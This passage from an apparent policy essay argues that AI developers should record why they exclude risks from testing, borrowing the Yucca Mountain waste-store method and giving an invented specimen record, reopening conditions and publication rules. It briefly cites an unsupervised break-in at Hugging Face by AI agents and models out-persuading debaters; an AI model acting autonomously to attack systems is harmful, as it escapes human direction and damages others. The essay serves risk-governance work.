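The law could also discourage detail. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short framework with few promises. The risk of fines is a weaker reason to avoid recording exclusions, because a developer can explain a past decision without promising anything about the future.

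In the August 2025 version of METR's example framework, the imaginary developer uses its model cards to describe "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them". Any developer could copy that line, and it would fill most of the gap in documentation, though METR presents the framework as an example and not as its view of an ideal one.

### How nuclear waste engineers record exclusions

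Engineers who plan underground stores for nuclear waste have a much more developed method. They have to show that a store will be safe for thousands of years, so they begin by listing everything that might affect it. They call the entries "features, events and processes". A crack in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the slow corrosion of a metal container is a process. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency keeps an international list that national programmes can use as a starting point.

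The best-known catalogue is for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy applied in 2008 for a licence to build a store. The government later abandoned the project, but the catalogue is still a useful example. It has more than 300 entries, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules required the department to give a technical basis for including or excluding them. The department could exclude an entry on three grounds:

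- **Low probability:** the event had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years. The regulators later restated this as 1 in 100 million per year.
- **Low consequence:** leaving the entry out would not significantly change the estimated radiation dose or release.
- **Regulation:** the rules themselves put the matter outside the assessment. For example, they told the department not to guess how society or human biology would change.

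The entry for magma entering the store shows how this worked. There are small extinct volcanoes near Yucca Mountain, and molten rock could rise through the waste tunnels. The department asked ten volcano experts to estimate how often this would happen. For the final layout of the store, their average estimate was about 1 in 59 million per year, with a range from about 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 18 million.

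The range spanned the cut-off of 1 in 100 million, so the department could have found experts to support either decision. It used the average, which was just above the cut-off, and included the entry. It then had to model what would happen if magma damaged the waste containers, and if an eruption carried waste to the surface in volcanic ash.

AI developers could copy several parts of this method. The catalogue shows whether the department left out an entry because it was improbable, harmless or excluded by the rules. OpenAI's explanation of its nuclear decision, by contrast, mixes two reasons, secrecy and physical barriers. The department also needed a reason for including each entry, so a reviewer could look for entries that weren't worth the effort.

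The low cut-off also limits the combined probability of the excluded events. If the department had excluded 300 independent events, each just under the cut-off, the chance of at least one happening in 10,000 years would be about 3%. For the 200 AI harms in the earlier example, the chance of at least one was 18% in a single year.

The numerical cut-off is harder to copy. Geologists can study millions of years of eruptions around Yucca Mountain, while evaluators have only a few years of evidence about AI models. A developer that adopted the same cut-off would claim far more precision than its evidence supports. An AI developer's reasons for including or excluding a capability may also be out of date within months, whereas the catalogue for a waste store could stay useful for decades.

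### A specimen record

An AI developer could use a shorter version of these entries. The example below is for molecular manufacturing, the undiscovered technology discussed earlier. The numbers, the panel of five specialists and their opinions are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Designing machines that build objects molecule by molecule, in enough detail for a laboratory to make one |
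| Threat model | A well-funded laboratory gets a design from a model, builds the machine and uses it to mass-produce weapons. Nobody can describe the middle steps |
| Decision | No full test. A specialist spends two weeks a year on new research and tries a few simple tasks on each major model |
| Grounds | Models probably lack the capability, and nobody knows how to test for it |
| Assumed loss | $100 billion |
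| Estimate | About a 1 in 30,000 chance of the harm in the next year. The specialists' own estimates ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500 |
| Dissent | One chemist, who gave the estimate of 1 in 500, thinks that models for protein design are already close to some of the missing steps |
| Owner | The head of chemical and biological testing, who can order a full test |
| Review date | Six months from the decision |
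| Reopening conditions | A laboratory demonstrates one of the missing steps; a model suggests a step that outside chemists think is worth trying; or somebody publishes a credible test |
| Precaution after reopening | The developer restricts the model's most advanced chemistry tools until the owner has decided |

The record should show where the estimate came from. In this case, the panel's median answers were a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model has the capability, a 1 in 2 chance that someone would then try to use it, and a 1 in 5 chance that the attempt would succeed. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. The developer then allowed a 1 in 20 chance that this reasoning was flawed and a 1 in 2,000 chance of the harm if it was:

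(0.00001 × 0.95) + (0.0005 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0000345, or about 1 in 29,000

In the earlier example of light checks, a light check was worthwhile if the probability was above 1 in 100,000, and a full test was worthwhile if it was above about 1 in 17,000. This estimate falls between the two, so the developer chose the light check. Any of these numbers could be wrong, but a reviewer who disagrees can see which one to challenge.

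The record should also show how the developer combined the specialists' answers. If it had averaged their five overall estimates, the chemist's 1 in 500 alone would have raised the average to at least 1 in 2,500. At that probability, a $500,000 test would be worth running if it averted only 1.25% of the loss. The exclusion would then depend almost entirely on the lack of a credible test, so the publication of one has to be a reopening condition.

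Naming an owner matters because someone has to act when a condition is met. A precaution that applies automatically once a decision is reopened also reduces the harm from delays like TEPCO's before the Fukushima accident.

Two or three lines are enough to document the exclusion of a capability that is clearly harmless or impossible. If a developer spent two days on each of 300 entries, the work would take one person more than two years, and the developer would be tempted to copy the same paragraphs from entry to entry, as American regulators did with the accident sections of their environmental statements. A full record is most useful when the estimate is near the break-even point, when experts disagree strongly, or when the developer has dropped a capability it used to test.

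### Choosing reopening conditions

A promise to look again "if circumstances change" is of little use, because nobody can tell when it applies. A good reopening condition is something that a particular person could notice, and it should match the reason for the exclusion:

| Reason for exclusion | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|
| Models probably lack the capability | A model succeeds at an easier version of the task, or another developer's model shows the capability |
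| Nobody would attempt the harm | Investigators find someone planning it or gathering what they would need |
| An attempt would fail | An obstacle weakens, for example because specialised equipment becomes easy to buy |
| Nobody can describe the route or build a test | A researcher publishes a credible threat model or test |
| The developer can't afford the test | The budget grows or the test becomes cheaper |
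| The harm is too small to count as severe | New evidence shows that many smaller harms add up, or the developer changes its definition |

OpenAI could have used conditions like these in April 2025. For persuasion, a suitable condition would have been evidence linking it to deaths or very large losses from fraud. The experiments in which AI models beat champion debaters would not have met that condition, but would have met one based on capability, such as a model outperforming expert persuaders.

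For long-range autonomy, the condition could have been an unsupervised attack by OpenAI's own agents. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly have met it, but only after the harm had happened. A better condition would have been an earlier sign, such as agents working together for hours on a task without human direction.

Conditions cover only the changes somebody anticipated, so each exclusion also needs a review date. In the November 2025 version of METR's example framework, the developer runs quick evaluations whenever effective computing power doubles and before giving a model new tools. It repeats its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. A developer could review its exclusions at the same times, when the relevant staff would already be looking at new results.

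### Publishing the reasons without publishing a guide to harm

Publishing the reasons for exclusions lets outside experts find mistakes. A virologist, for example, might notice that a developer excluded a capability because of an obstacle that no longer exists. Other developers could also learn about a danger they had missed. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to quietly stop testing for a capability when its models start to do well on the test.

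Publishing a detailed threat model may give an attacker ideas, and publishing a list of exclusions also shows where the developer isn't looking. How much this matters depends on the reason for the exclusion. If models lack the capability, a criminal gains little from knowing that nobody tests for it. But if the developer believes that its model has the capability and that nobody has thought of misusing it, publishing the record could give someone the idea, making misuse more likely than the developer estimated.

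A developer can deal with most of this by splitting the record into public and confidential parts. It is usually safe to publish the general name of the capability, the type of reason, the review date and whether anyone dissented. The detailed threat model, the partial successes in testing and the obstacles an attacker would face can go in a confidential annex for a regulator or a government testing body such as AISI. The need for secrecy does not excuse a developer from doing the analysis, as the Ninth Circuit held in the Diablo Canyon case.

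A developer could put embarrassing material in the confidential annex by calling it dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this risk. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could apply the same rule to its exclusions and publish a numbered index, so that outsiders would at least know how many entries were confidential and when each was last reviewed.

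An index of this kind would also begin the complete record of exclusions that other fields lack, but five years is rather short for that purpose. To confirm that excluded harms have an annual probability below 0.1%, researchers would need about 600 independent exclusions with no harm over five years, twice as many as they would need over ten.
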